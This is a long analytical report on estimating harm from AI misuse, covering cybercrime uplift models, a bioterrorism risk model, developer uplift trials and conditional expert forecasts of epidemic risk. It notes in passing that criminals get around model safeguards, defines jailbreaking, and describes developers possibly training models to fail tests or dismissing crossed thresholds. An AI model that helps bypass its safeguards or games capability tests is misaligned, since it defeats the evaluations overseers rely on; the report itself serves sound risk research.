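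Each round of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This matters because an expert who expects AI to have a large effect on one factor may expect the same of the others. Suppose one expert thinks AI will double each of the four factors and another thinks it will change nothing. The first expects losses to be multiplied by 16 and the second by 1, for an average of 8.5. If the simulation instead picked an expert separately for each factor, each factor would be multiplied by 1.5 on average, and losses by only about 5. Many of the simulated results would also be ones that neither expert believes.

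### What the models produced

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by a lone amateur had the largest proportional increase. The language models' explanation was that AI can already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Expected losses were generally higher still with a model that had saturated both benchmarks, and the estimates were more uncertain. There was no clear pattern in whether AI helped amateurs or professionals more.

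The researchers then worked out how much each factor had contributed. In the first section's fraud example, AI raised the number of attempts and the success rate by 50% each and the loss per success by 20%, and the total grew by more than the sum of the three increases. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI compares their logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The logarithms of 1.5, 1.5 and 1.2 are about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, so the first two changes each account for 41% of the growth and the third for 18%. This is a simple case of a *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly.

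The most important factor varied across the nine scenarios, and some factors that drove the increase in one scenario hardly mattered in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the language models predicted that fear of the police and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts.

The paired scenarios gave mixed evidence about whether AI lets attackers choose bigger targets. The number of groups attacking small companies with ransomware rose, while the number attacking large companies hardly changed. Among power companies, AI attracted relatively more attackers to large targets, but successful attacks on them rose less than those on small ones.

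All these results assume that criminals have full access to the AI model's abilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using an open model with the safeguards removed. The researchers did not adjust for limited access because people can still get around the safeguards of leading models. If a company's safeguards stopped most criminals, its model would add less harm than the estimates imply.

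### Two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce harm

In the scenarios of ransomware against large companies and of espionage by a leading state, expected losses were lower with October 2025 AI than without it. The researchers explain that the language models predicted current AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers and sometimes mislead them, and that small reductions in several factors become a large reduction when multiplied. But the language models also predicted that the most capable state attackers could limit the problem, and such attackers could presumably stop using a tool that made them worse.

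The second reason is an artefact of the method. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values. The language models received these ranges but often gave narrower, more symmetrical ones for attackers with AI. That can lower the mean even when the best guess rises, as in this invented example.

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 10 | 40 | 13.5 |
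| With AI | 6 | 12 | 18 | 12 |

The best guess has gone up by 20%, but the mean has gone down by 11%. If all four factors changed this way, expected losses would fall by 38%, even though the language model's best guess was that AI had increased every factor.

The same artefact reduced individual factors in several scenarios where the total went up, so some of the seven increases may be too small. It also affects comparisons between scenarios, because it can lower the result more when the baseline is more lopsided. The researchers recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more useful for showing directions and priorities. Even the ranking of the eight scenarios that language models estimated needs some caution, since a scenario might be near the bottom because of the shape of its baseline.

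### A detailed model or a direct estimate

The commenter who preferred to ask experts directly for the total yearly damage objected to more than the missing links between profits, attacks and defences. He argued that an estimate is only as good as its list of things that could each change the total by a large factor. Governments or companies might take drastic action once losses became very high, and AI might make new kinds of attacks possible. Defenders could use AI to find flaws in their own software, but might be unable to fix them quickly enough. None of the nine models includes any of this, but an expert estimating the total can at least try to allow for it.

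He also questioned the comparison with nuclear safety, which SaferAI uses to argue that rough early models improve with time. He thought modelling contributes much more to estimating the risk from a reactor, while multiplying the numbers of attackers and attempts by success rates and damage adds little to what a cybersecurity expert already believes. He also thought benchmark scores leave out most of what experts could learn about a model. He gave the example of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, whose scores he didn't consider very informative about its potential impact.

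SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation of its current approach. It is working to add other evidence, such as tests on simulated networks, incident reports and records of how models behave during tests. It defended the detailed models mainly because they show where the risk comes from. For example, the human experts' estimates implied that, without AI, gaining higher access rights is a bigger obstacle for ransomware groups than spreading through the network, but that with the AI of late 2025, spreading is the bigger obstacle, which could change what a company decides to protect first.

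SaferAI was less sure about accuracy. It had argued that experts who estimate a total may each imagine a different scenario, but it conceded that averaging over their assumptions might help, as it does when a crowd guesses a number. It had no good counterargument and hadn't tested this.

If experts estimated total yearly damage directly, they would probably disagree widely. SaferAI's own panel agreed least about quantities without an upper limit, and yearly damage is one of those. Totals that differ by a factor of 100 wouldn't help a company choose a safeguard, even if the disagreement accurately reflected what experts know. Experts could also estimate attackers' costs instead of probability or total damage. Murray and colleagues cite an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, who used more than 12,000 incidents to find the steps that cost attackers the most and then measured how much AI reduces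 those costs. People can observe costs in a test, but an analyst still has to work out how many more attacks lower costs would cause.

SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it will not have the yearly loss figures that made a cybercrime baseline possible.

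## From AI uplift to expected deaths in bioterrorism models

Righetti combined reference classes, surveys and interviews into a baseline for deliberate epidemics, then asked how many more deaths a year we should expect if a trial showed that an AI model helps people make a virus.

He counts only "lone wolves", meaning individuals or groups of up to five who take no direction from a state or a terrorist organisation, and only epidemics that kill more than 10,000 people within three years. He chose lone wolves partly because they are among the people least able to succeed today, which leaves AI the most room to improve their chances. The model leaves out states, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person, so he treats its results as more of a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

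### Six factors and three kinds of people

The model splits the usual formula into six factors:

yearly deaths = people × laboratory success × practical success × share who try × chance of an epidemic × deaths per epidemic

"People" means those who could afford the equipment. Laboratory success is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory with nobody trying to stop them. Practical success is the share of people who could do this who would also get past obstacles such as the police. Someone counts as trying if they spend at least a month of the year working to make a virus as a weapon.

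Righetti estimates the first four factors separately for three groups. The arrows show which values he changes when AI helps.

| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Practical success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| People who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

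He puts the chance that an attack starts an epidemic at about 20% for every group. He puts the deaths per epidemic at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million.

The numbers of people are the best documented, because they were scaled up to the world from American degree statistics. The evidence for the laboratory success rates is much weaker. For novices, the estimates were 0% to 5% from an earlier panel of 12 experts, about 1% implied by a Forecasting Research Institute survey, and 0.02% from a crude calculation based on error rates in other technical work. The practical success rate for novices is 26% in the tables of results, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. The tables also label it as the share of attackers who would be caught, although the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.

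Multiplying the central values gives a 0.16% chance of an epidemic each year without AI help, close to the 0.15% from Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation. Biology PhDs are only about a sixth of the people who could carry out an attack, but they account for about three quarters of this risk, because Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely to try as science graduates are. Four reviewers of his report thought that people with technical degrees are less likely to become extremists, and two argued the opposite.

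### What a trial result changes

The scenario with AI help assumes the results of two hypothetical tests. The first is a randomised trial in which 100 science graduates have three months and $100,000 to make a virus about as complex as influenza. One group uses the best AI models available, without refusals, and the other has the internet and AI models no better than those of 2023. Access to the best models raises the success rate by ten percentage points. In the second test, a panel of judges rates attack plans that people wrote with AI help as satisfactory, with an average score of 7 out of 9.

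Righetti uses the first result to raise science graduates' chance of laboratory success from 1% to 11%. The second result doesn't change his calculation. He had already set the chance of practical success higher than for ordinary novices, because anyone who succeeds in the laboratory is probably unusually capable. With AI, less capable people would reach that stage, and he assumes that this cancels out the help they get with planning.

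His other changes are judgements about indirect effects. He assumes that an AI model good enough to help graduates would also help PhDs and people without a science degree, and that more people would try if they expected to succeed. Adding the changes to the central values one at a time shows how much the result depends on them.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
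| Science graduates' laboratory success rises to 11% | 0.47% |
| Laboratory success also rises for the other two groups | 0.69% |
| Graduates and other people also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The uplift that the trial measures would triple the risk by itself. The sevenfold increase in Righetti's results also depends on other assumptions, including that more people would try, which no laboratory trial can test. One reviewer considered raising the share who try but decided that it was too speculative, and two others made similar comments. But leaving out an increase in attempts could be a large mistake. When Righetti raised only graduates' laboratory success, to 10%, yearly deaths stayed below 10,000. When he also assumed that more graduates would try (one in a million), yearly deaths exceeded 100,000.

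Even the uplift measured in the trial doesn't transfer directly to the model. Volunteers in a paid trial have a reason to stay for three months, but Righetti estimates that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of work would continue for three. If AI adds ten points for people who last three months and nothing for those who give up sooner, the average gain at that stage is about three points, plus whatever AI adds for the few who continue longer.

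A trial of this size would also be imprecise. Suppose the 100 participants are split evenly, and five people succeed with AI and none without. The difference is ten percentage points, but a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if AI had no effect. The five successes are compatible with a true success rate with AI anywhere from 3% to 22%.

### From probability to deaths and dollars

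Righetti's full report has the yearly probability of an epidemic rising from 0.15% to 1.0%, with about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Righetti's summary on GovAI's website gives an increase from 0.1% to 0.6% and about 10,000 expected deaths. The full report cites a paper from October 2025, so it can't be older than that paper. The summary has no date and doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear which version came first or why the estimates differ. The summary's probabilities match the reviewers' medians in the full report, which may be a coincidence.

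Dividing the extra deaths by the extra probability shows what each version assumes about severity:

12,000 / 0.0085 ≈ 1.4 million deaths per epidemic

10,000 / 0.005 = 2 million deaths per epidemic

The second calculation assumes that the 10,000 deaths are the increase, not the total. The web summary's rise in probability is about 40% smaller, but its implied severity is higher, so the deaths fall by only about 17%.

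Severity matters even more across the range Righetti considers plausible. Adding 0.85 percentage points to the yearly probability would mean 850 expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 100,000 people, and 85,000 if it killed 10 million. In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses. The yearly probability is only a little higher, at 1.3%, but the expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because Righetti raises the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

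Neither division gives 2.5 million, the value used in the model. Based on the full report, the likely reason is that the headline figures are medians, the middle results of Righetti's simulations. He calls them expected deaths, but the average is higher because a few simulated results are very large. The baseline has a median of 2,000 deaths and a 90% range from 146 to 35,000. If the results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, the average is about four times the median, both in the baseline and in the scenario with AI. The extra expected deaths would then be closer to 50,000 a year than 12,000.

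To convert deaths into dollars, Righetti multiplies them by the *value of a statistical life*, which governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. He takes a figure of $8.75 million from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, so 12,000 deaths are worth $105 billion, which he rounds to $100 billion. The estimate leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage. It also applies an American value to victims around the world. He mentions a global value of $3 million, which would reduce the total to $36 billion.

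The web summary gives fewer deaths but a higher cost of $120 billion, or $12 million per death, so Righetti must have used a higher value for each life or included other kinds of damage. If a company compared either total with a dollar limit, the result would depend on this choice as much as on any evidence about AI.

### Eleven reviewers

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to check his numbers. He picked experts who had published different views, and the Forecasting Research Institute recommended superforecasters who had given high-quality answers in its earlier survey. Each reviewer read a draft of his reasoning and filled in a survey, which he expected to take about five hours in total. They gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every factor, saw the overall estimate the model calculated from their answers, and could replace it with their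 own. They then saw a summary of the group's answers and could revise theirs.

The last column of the table divides the extra deaths by the extra probability, as above.

| Source | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Expected deaths a year | Extra deaths | Implied deaths per extra epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, full report | 0.15% → 1.0% | 2,000 → 14,000 | 12,000 | 1.4 million |
| Righetti, web summary | 0.1% → 0.6% | not given | 10,000 | 2.0 million |
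| Median of all 11 reviewers | 0.1% → 0.6% | 2,000 → 8,000 | 6,000 | 1.2 million |
| Median of the six experts | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 | 2,000 | 0.5 million |

Righetti concludes that the reviewers' medians were similar to his own, which is fair for the yearly totals, given how uncertain those are. The agreement is weaker for the harm that AI adds, where their medians imply 2,000 extra deaths a year, a sixth of his figure. A developer needs to know this increase, although subtracting one median from another is a crude way to estimate it because the two may come from different people.

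The individual answers were much further apart than the medians. For some factors, one reviewer's 90% range didn't overlap with another's. The uncertainty grew with each step of the calculation. The typical range covered about a factor of 10 for the number of people able to make a virus, a factor of 100 for the probability of an epidemic and a factor of 1,000 for deaths. For the scenario with AI help, the experts' range was 500 to 550,000 deaths a year.

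The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and estimates before answering, which probably pulled their answers towards his, so they are not a fully independent check. Some still disagreed with him in their comments. One didn't believe that AI would solve the technical problems for a lone attacker. Five doubted that practical success was a useful separate factor, and another found it too intertwined with laboratory success to estimate.

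### What developers' trials measure

Nobody has published a positive result from a trial like the one Righetti imagines. The evidence AI companies publish comes mostly from uplift trials in which people write plans or answer questions and graders score their work.

OpenAI ran an early uplift trial in 2024, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Access to a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

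Anthropic's later trials found larger effects. In 2025, people who planned how to acquire a biological weapon with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had treated a fivefold gain as a sign of significant risk. But the internet-only group scored 25%, so a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125%, which is possible only if the scale exceeds 100%.

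Anthropic also tested how much its models helped people write instructions for reconstructing a virus. It reported an uplift of 1.82 times for Opus 4 and 1.97 times for Opus 4.5, whose trial used participants with doctorates. Both figures come from small groups and lack uncertainty intervals, which can be wide for groups that size. Suppose ten people without AI score 30% on average and ten with AI score 60%, and individual scores in both groups typically differ from the average by 25 points. The measured uplift is 2, but the data are compatible with a true uplift between about 1.1 and 3.6.

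The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in 2026, describes a trial of 33 biologists with doctorates. Participants with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The difference was statistically significant and amounts to an uplift of 1.7, the ratio of the two scores. The graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

These ratios are hard to use in a risk model. They depend on how well the comparison group does. If that group scores 0.37 out of 1, the ratio can't exceed 2.7, however good the AI model is. The ratios therefore can't show whether Mythos Preview is more or less dangerous than Opus 4.5. A score also isn't a probability of success. A plan with nine good steps and one fatal mistake earns most of the marks but still fails, so an AI model could double the average score without making a single plan work.

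If an analyst ignores all this and assumes that an uplift of 2 doubles everyone's laboratory success, the yearly chance of an epidemic in Righetti's model rises from about 0.16% to 0.32%. That is far below the 1.0% in his scenario, which requires graduates' success to rise elevenfold.

### Hands-on work as the limit

AI models have improved most clearly on tests of knowledge. OpenAI's o3 (2025) answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a virology troubleshooting test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate as those without on eight biology benchmarks. But a 2025 randomised trial in a real laboratory found no significant overall gain for novices from using AI.

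The results are compatible if success depends mainly on hands-on skill. Imagine 1,000 novices, of whom 200 could find the right instructions on their own. Only 20 of the 1,000 could do the laboratory work, and 18 of those 20 are among the 200, because people who are persistent and careful tend to be good at both. Without AI, 18 people succeed. With an AI model, 900 have the right instructions, including all 20 who can do the laboratory work. The share who know what to do rises from 20% to 90%, but the number who succeed rises only from 18 to 20.

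The effect would be much larger if the people skilled at laboratory work were no better informed than everyone else. Only four of the 20 would then succeed without AI, and 18 would succeed with it. The uplift therefore depends on how much the skilled people already know, which a knowledge test can't measure.

The experts whom Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about the hands-on barrier. Some thought that even a biology PhD would struggle outside their own speciality. They argued that experiments rarely work the first time in a new laboratory, that much of the skill comes from practice and mentors, and that supervised students need months to learn it. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey supports a version of this view. Its median answers imply that few attackers would keep working for at least six months, but that those who did would account for 85% of the successes by science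 graduates without AI. To make a large difference, AI would have to help the many who give up sooner.

Others thought that most novices could succeed with online courses and resources. They pointed out that many of the best-known examples of skills that people can't learn from written instructions date from the 1980s and 1990s. Since then, methods have become simpler, and laboratories can buy kits for steps that used to take skill. AI can already interpret photographs of failed experiments, and Righetti expects that future models could help with the hands-on work itself, by watching someone through a camera and correcting them or by automating some steps. The novices in the 2025 trial also lost time to incorrect answers from models that are now more than a year old, so the trial probably understates what current models can do.

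The difficulty of hands-on lab work matters least for people who already have the skills, but the published laboratory trials have tested novices. In Righetti's model, if AI doubled the success rate of biology PhDs and helped no one else, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.28%.

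## Forecasts conditional on capability test results

Righetti's model uses six separate factors to turn a trial result into expected deaths. A *conditional forecast* takes fewer steps. A researcher asks people how likely a catastrophe is in some future year, then asks again assuming that an AI model has passed a named test or that governments have required a particular safeguard. The difference between a person's two answers shows how much the test result or safeguard changes their estimate.

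Developers test models before releasing them, and they have a commercial interest in how they interpret the scores. If a panel writes down in advance what a score would mean, it is harder to dismiss the test afterwards.

### The 2025 biorisk survey

In the largest survey of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also asked how that probability would change under 13 hypothetical AI capabilities.

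Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, about 11 in biosecurity only, and about eight in laboratory biology only. They included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tank researchers, and people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity. The think tank researchers and workshop attendees may have been more worried about the subject than biologists in general.

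The main test condition was that an AI model matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI's o3 has beaten individual specialists on this test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting practical laboratory work, and that 57 expert virologists helped to develop it. Another condition was that AI enables half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus.

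| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables 50% of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Some of the other capabilities raised the median by a similar amount. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a post about the survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives figures only for the experts and describes the superforecasters' results as similar. This similarity is unusual, because the two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight in FRI's earlier tournament.

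The institute's chart shows a 95% confidence interval around each median, which describes how much the median might change with a different sample of experts. The interval gets narrower as more people answer, even if they disagree as much as before. The ranges given by Righetti's 11 reviewers better show how uncertain individual experts are. Their typical 90% range for an epidemic started by a lone attacker was 0.01% to 1% a year without AI help and 0.1% to 3.3% with it. The top of the range without AI help is therefore above the middle of the range with it, which is 0.6%.

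These medians are close to Righetti's estimates of 0.15% and 1.0%, but this is weak confirmation because he co-authored the survey and his model uses data from an FRI survey. The events also differ. Taken literally, "human-caused" would include attacks by states and laboratory accidents, which his model leaves out, but the survey's threshold for deaths is ten times as high as his.

The survey's answers are probabilities that an epidemic kills more than 100,000 people, so they give only a minimum for expected deaths. At 100,000 deaths per epidemic, an annual probability of 0.3% gives 300 expected deaths a year, and 1.5% gives 1,500. The true figures would be higher because some epidemics would kill far more than 100,000.

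### What the experts expected from safeguards

The researchers asked the experts to assume that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza, then asked how two measures would change the risk. One was a requirement that companies keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect those models against *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse. The other was laws in major economies requiring companies that make DNA and similar molecules to screen their customers and orders.

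In the 50% scenario, the median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% with both measures in place, so the measures removed about 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the capability had added. In the 10% scenario, the median returned almost to 0.3%.

Neither measure has to be nearly perfect to produce this result. If each prevented two thirds of the added risk, and they failed independently, a ninth of the added risk would remain. That is about 0.1 percentage points, which brings the total to 0.4%. The combination would work less well if the same attackers could get past both, for example if a model without safeguards helped them avoid screening.

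The 0.4% figure also depends on demanding political conditions. Requiring companies to keep weights private does nothing about weights people have already downloaded, so the rule would have to come before the release of a dangerous open model. Screening would have to be compulsory in all the major economies. An official assessing a weaker law in one country would need a different forecast.

### Do the numbers fit together?

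A set of conditional forecasts has to obey the *law of total probability*. If T is the event that a model gets the test result and H is the harm, then

P(H) = P(T) × P(H given T) + P(not T) × P(H given not T)

The overall probability is an average of the probabilities in the two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. The last term can't be negative, so P(T) × P(H given T) can't be larger than P(H). With the survey's medians, this gives

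P(T) ≤ 0.3% / 1.5% = 20%

Anyone who gives both answers must therefore think there is at most a 20% chance of the test result. A chance of exactly 20% would mean that an epidemic could happen only if a model got the result. The table shows what the two answers imply for other probabilities.

| Chance of the test result | Implied risk without the result | Risk with the result, relative to risk without it |
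|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% | 5 times |
| 5% | 0.24% | 6 times |
| 10% | 0.17% | 9 times |
| 15% | 0.09% | 17 times |
| 20% | 0% | no finite ratio |
| 25% | −0.1% | impossible |

The check depends on what "baseline" means. FRI calls the 0.3% a baseline, but one of its charts labels the same forecast "unconditional". An unconditional forecast already includes the chance that AI will improve a great deal before 2028, so subtracting it from 1.5% understates the marginal risk. If a forecaster gives the test result a 10% chance, these two forecasts imply a risk of 0.17% without that result, so the result would raise the risk ninefold rather than fivefold. If some respondents took "baseline" to mean that AI would stay as it was, the law of total probability puts no limit on their answers, because their baseline forecasts cover only the case without the test result.

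The same reasoning applies to the safeguards. The 1.25% forecast already allows for the chance that governments adopt the measures. If an expert thought there was a 30% chance that governments would adopt both, their forecast if at least one was missing would be about 1.6%, and the fall to 0.4% would start from there instead of from 1.25%.

Most respondents probably thought the test result was unlikely. They were considering a test in the first quarter of 2026, and most of them didn't expect a model to match the best team until after 2030. The medians therefore look consistent, although confirming this would require each person's answers.

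Medians can also break the law when every respondent obeys it. Here are three invented forecasters whose answers are all consistent.

| Forecaster | Chance of the test result | Risk with the result | Risk without it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.23% |
| B | 60% | 1.5% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| C | 10% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Median of the column | 40% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

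The median overall risk and the median risk given the result match the survey's, but the median chance of the result is 40%, twice what the check allows. Combining the other medians gives an overall risk of 0.66%, more than double the median in the last column. This happens because each median may come from a different person. Researchers should therefore check each respondent's answers separately and point out contradictions while respondents can still revise their answers.

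For the averages to satisfy the law, the researcher has to weight each person's estimate of the risk given the result by how likely that person thought the result was. For A, B and C, this gives a group risk of 1.2%, with more than half of the weight on B. The weighting makes sense because forecasters who thought the result was likely gain credibility when it happens.

### A test result that came years early

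The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to Wish Pittsburgh. Most experts expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. After seeing how much weight the experts put on the virology test, Williams and colleagues worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to measure how well teams of virologists do on it. By April 2025, they had found that o3 could already match the best team. FRI adds that AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

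About two months after the survey ended, the forecasts of timing had proved wrong by at least five years. There had been signs of rapid progress. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 and found that the best score on the text-only part of the virology test had more than quadrupled. The forecasters may also have been unsure of the target, because the researchers measured the human teams' performance only after the survey.

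Taken literally, the median expert's forecast for 2028 is now 1.5%, because the condition is true. Someone who regards the test as a good measure of dangerous ability should raise their estimate to 1.5%, or higher if the speed of progress also surprised them. Someone who concludes that the test was easier than it looked, and that a model can pass it without being much help in a laboratory, would keep an estimate close to 0.3%. Both reactions are reasonable, and the survey can't settle which is right, because experts estimated the risk given the result, not given that the result came five years early.

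A company can abuse the second reaction to dismiss any threshold its model crosses. A panel could guard against this by specifying in advance what would count as evidence that a test was too easy, such as a laboratory trial in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it. A little evidence of this kind already exists. In a 2026 follow-up survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their 2028 estimates after learning the results of such a trial.

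### Choosing which questions to ask

Each condition takes up respondents' time, so researchers need a way to choose the ones that would change forecasts most. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that FRI developed for this purpose and tried between May 2022 and October 2023. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network. The node at one end is the outcome that people care about, and the other nodes are earlier events that would make it more or less likely.

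The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each about the probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. Each interviewee estimated this probability, then suggested events that were at least 10% likely by a certain year and would raise the probability a lot. They picked the best of these events, estimated how likely the outcome would be if that event happened, and then did the same for later years. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise criteria for deciding the answers, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their forecast of the outcome.

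To compare questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculate the *value of information*, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. For an old probability p and a new probability q, the size of a change is

D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast stays the same. If U is the outcome and c the event in the question, then

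value = P(c) × D(P(U given c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U given not c), P(U))

People who are almost certain about the outcome can't learn much from any question, so the researchers divide the value by the most that the person could gain, which is the value of learning for certain whether U will happen:

maximum = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p), where p = P(U)

Suppose, using the biorisk survey's numbers, that a forecaster puts the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model gets the virology result. If they give that result a 10% chance, their forecast without it must be 0.17%. The two changes have sizes of 0.0122 and 0.00035, and averaging them by probability gives a value of 0.0015. The maximum is 0.0204, so learning the answer would remove about 7.5% of the forecaster's uncertainty. If the forecaster gives the result only a 1% chance, learning the answer would remove about 0.6%, even though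 the result would still raise their forecast to 1.5%.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the 10 most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all 10 platform questions. The most informative, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffective response, would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty on average. The most informative platform question, about OpenAI solving the problem of controlling superintelligent AI, would remove 0.28%. Among questions with answers due by 2030, their questions were nine times as informative on average as the platform questions.

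The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because people on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected those questions for their value as indicators. Only eight superforecasters rated the questions. All were relatively sceptical about AI risk, and many of their forecasts were snap judgements that took a minute or less. A question's value also depends on who is asked, since the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while the experts were more interested in whether AI systems had the goals their developers intended.

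A question's value also depends on people's estimates of how likely the event is, and the virology test shows how wrong these can be. Forecasters who expected the result after 2030 would have given a question about early 2026 almost no value, although the result came in 2025. Researchers who keep only the highest-scoring questions will tend to drop warning signs that everyone considers unlikely. Someone choosing tests for an AI company could also keep a few questions about events that would change forecasts dramatically, however unlikely those events seem. The interviewers asked experts for the risk given each event but not for the probability of the event, and later wrote that they should have asked for both. Without that probability, nobody can calculate the question's value or check the answers for consistency.

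A tree also forces people to use somebody else's list of events. *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* notes that people often disagree because they divide the world up differently, so asking them all about the same events may miss what they disagree about.

### Signals and causes

In McCaslin and colleagues' trees, an event could cause the outcome or just be a sign of something else that did. That is fine for a warning system, but it can mislead a company that wants to know how much harm its own model would do.

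In an invented example, AI has a 10% chance of improving very quickly. The yearly risk of an epidemic is 2% if it does and 0.1% if it doesn't, so the overall risk is 0.29%. A model passes some test 90% of the time in the fast case and 5% of the time in the slow one. The risk given a pass is about 1.4%, nearly five times the overall risk. Passing the test has no effect of its own, so a company that trained its model to fail would not reduce the risk. A pass raises the estimate only because it means AI has probably improved quickly, including in ways the test doesn't measure.

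Now suppose companies start training their models on similar questions, and models in the slow case pass half the time. A pass then raises the risk only to 0.42%. The forecast was correct when the forecaster made it, but a pass has since become weaker evidence of risk.

Some respondents to the biorisk survey may have treated each capability partly as a sign that AI was very good at biology in general. The median forecast was 1.5% if AI scored well on a multiple-choice test and 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus. The second capability is much closer to an actual attack, so it should have raised forecasts more if respondents were considering only what each capability would allow people to do. The difference is small and could be noise, but respondents also gave similar forecasts for several other capabilities.

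Adding up the increases from different conditions can therefore give the wrong forecast. If a model meets two conditions that each raise the forecast from 0.3% to 1.5%, the risk isn't necessarily 2.7%, since both results may be evidence of the same underlying ability. An analyst who wants the risk given both results has to ask forecasters about them together. McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters about combinations of four events, but the number of combinations doubles with each added event, and 13 yes-or-no conditions have 8,192.

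Forecasts about safeguards can mislead in the opposite direction. A forecaster might assume that governments required DNA companies to screen orders because somebody had just attempted an attack, and so give a higher risk for a world with the law, even if the law itself reduces the risk. Williams and colleagues asked respondents to hold AI's abilities fixed, which removes some of this ambiguity, but the law could still be a response to a threat. A clearer question would specify why the measure was adopted, for example by saying that a treaty already under negotiation passed by one vote.

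Respondents also have difficulty with conditions they consider nearly impossible. To estimate the risk in 2028 given a result that they don't expect before 2035, they first have to imagine how it came so early. One expert might imagine a general breakthrough that also improved robots and laboratory automation, and another might imagine a model that had memorised textbooks. Their probabilities then apply to different scenarios, so the median has no clear meaning. Asking experts about 13 capabilities in turn may also suggest to them that each one ought to change their answer, as the ordered puzzles did for some of SaferAI's experts.

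Researchers can reduce these problems by asking two versions of each question. In the first, respondents learn only that some model has passed the test. In the second, they assume that a particular company releases a model with that ability next month and that everything else develops as they expected. The first answer helps a government watch for danger, and the second is closer to the marginal risk that a company needs to know before a release.

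## Estimating severity with heavy-tailed distributions and scenarios

The biorisk survey gives only a minimum for expected deaths because it doesn't show how far an epidemic's death toll would exceed 100,000. Righetti's plausible range extends to 10 million deaths. Past disasters could help narrow that range, but their average is a poor guide because they vary so much in size.

### Power laws

Adult heights cluster around a typical value, with even the most extreme within about a factor of two of it, but city sizes do not cluster this way. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) point out that the average American town or city had 8,226 inhabitants in the 2000 census. This average is useless for most purposes because so many people live in cities hundreds of times larger.

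A quantity X follows a *power law* above some minimum m if the chance that it reaches size x is

P(X ≥ x) = (m / x)^α

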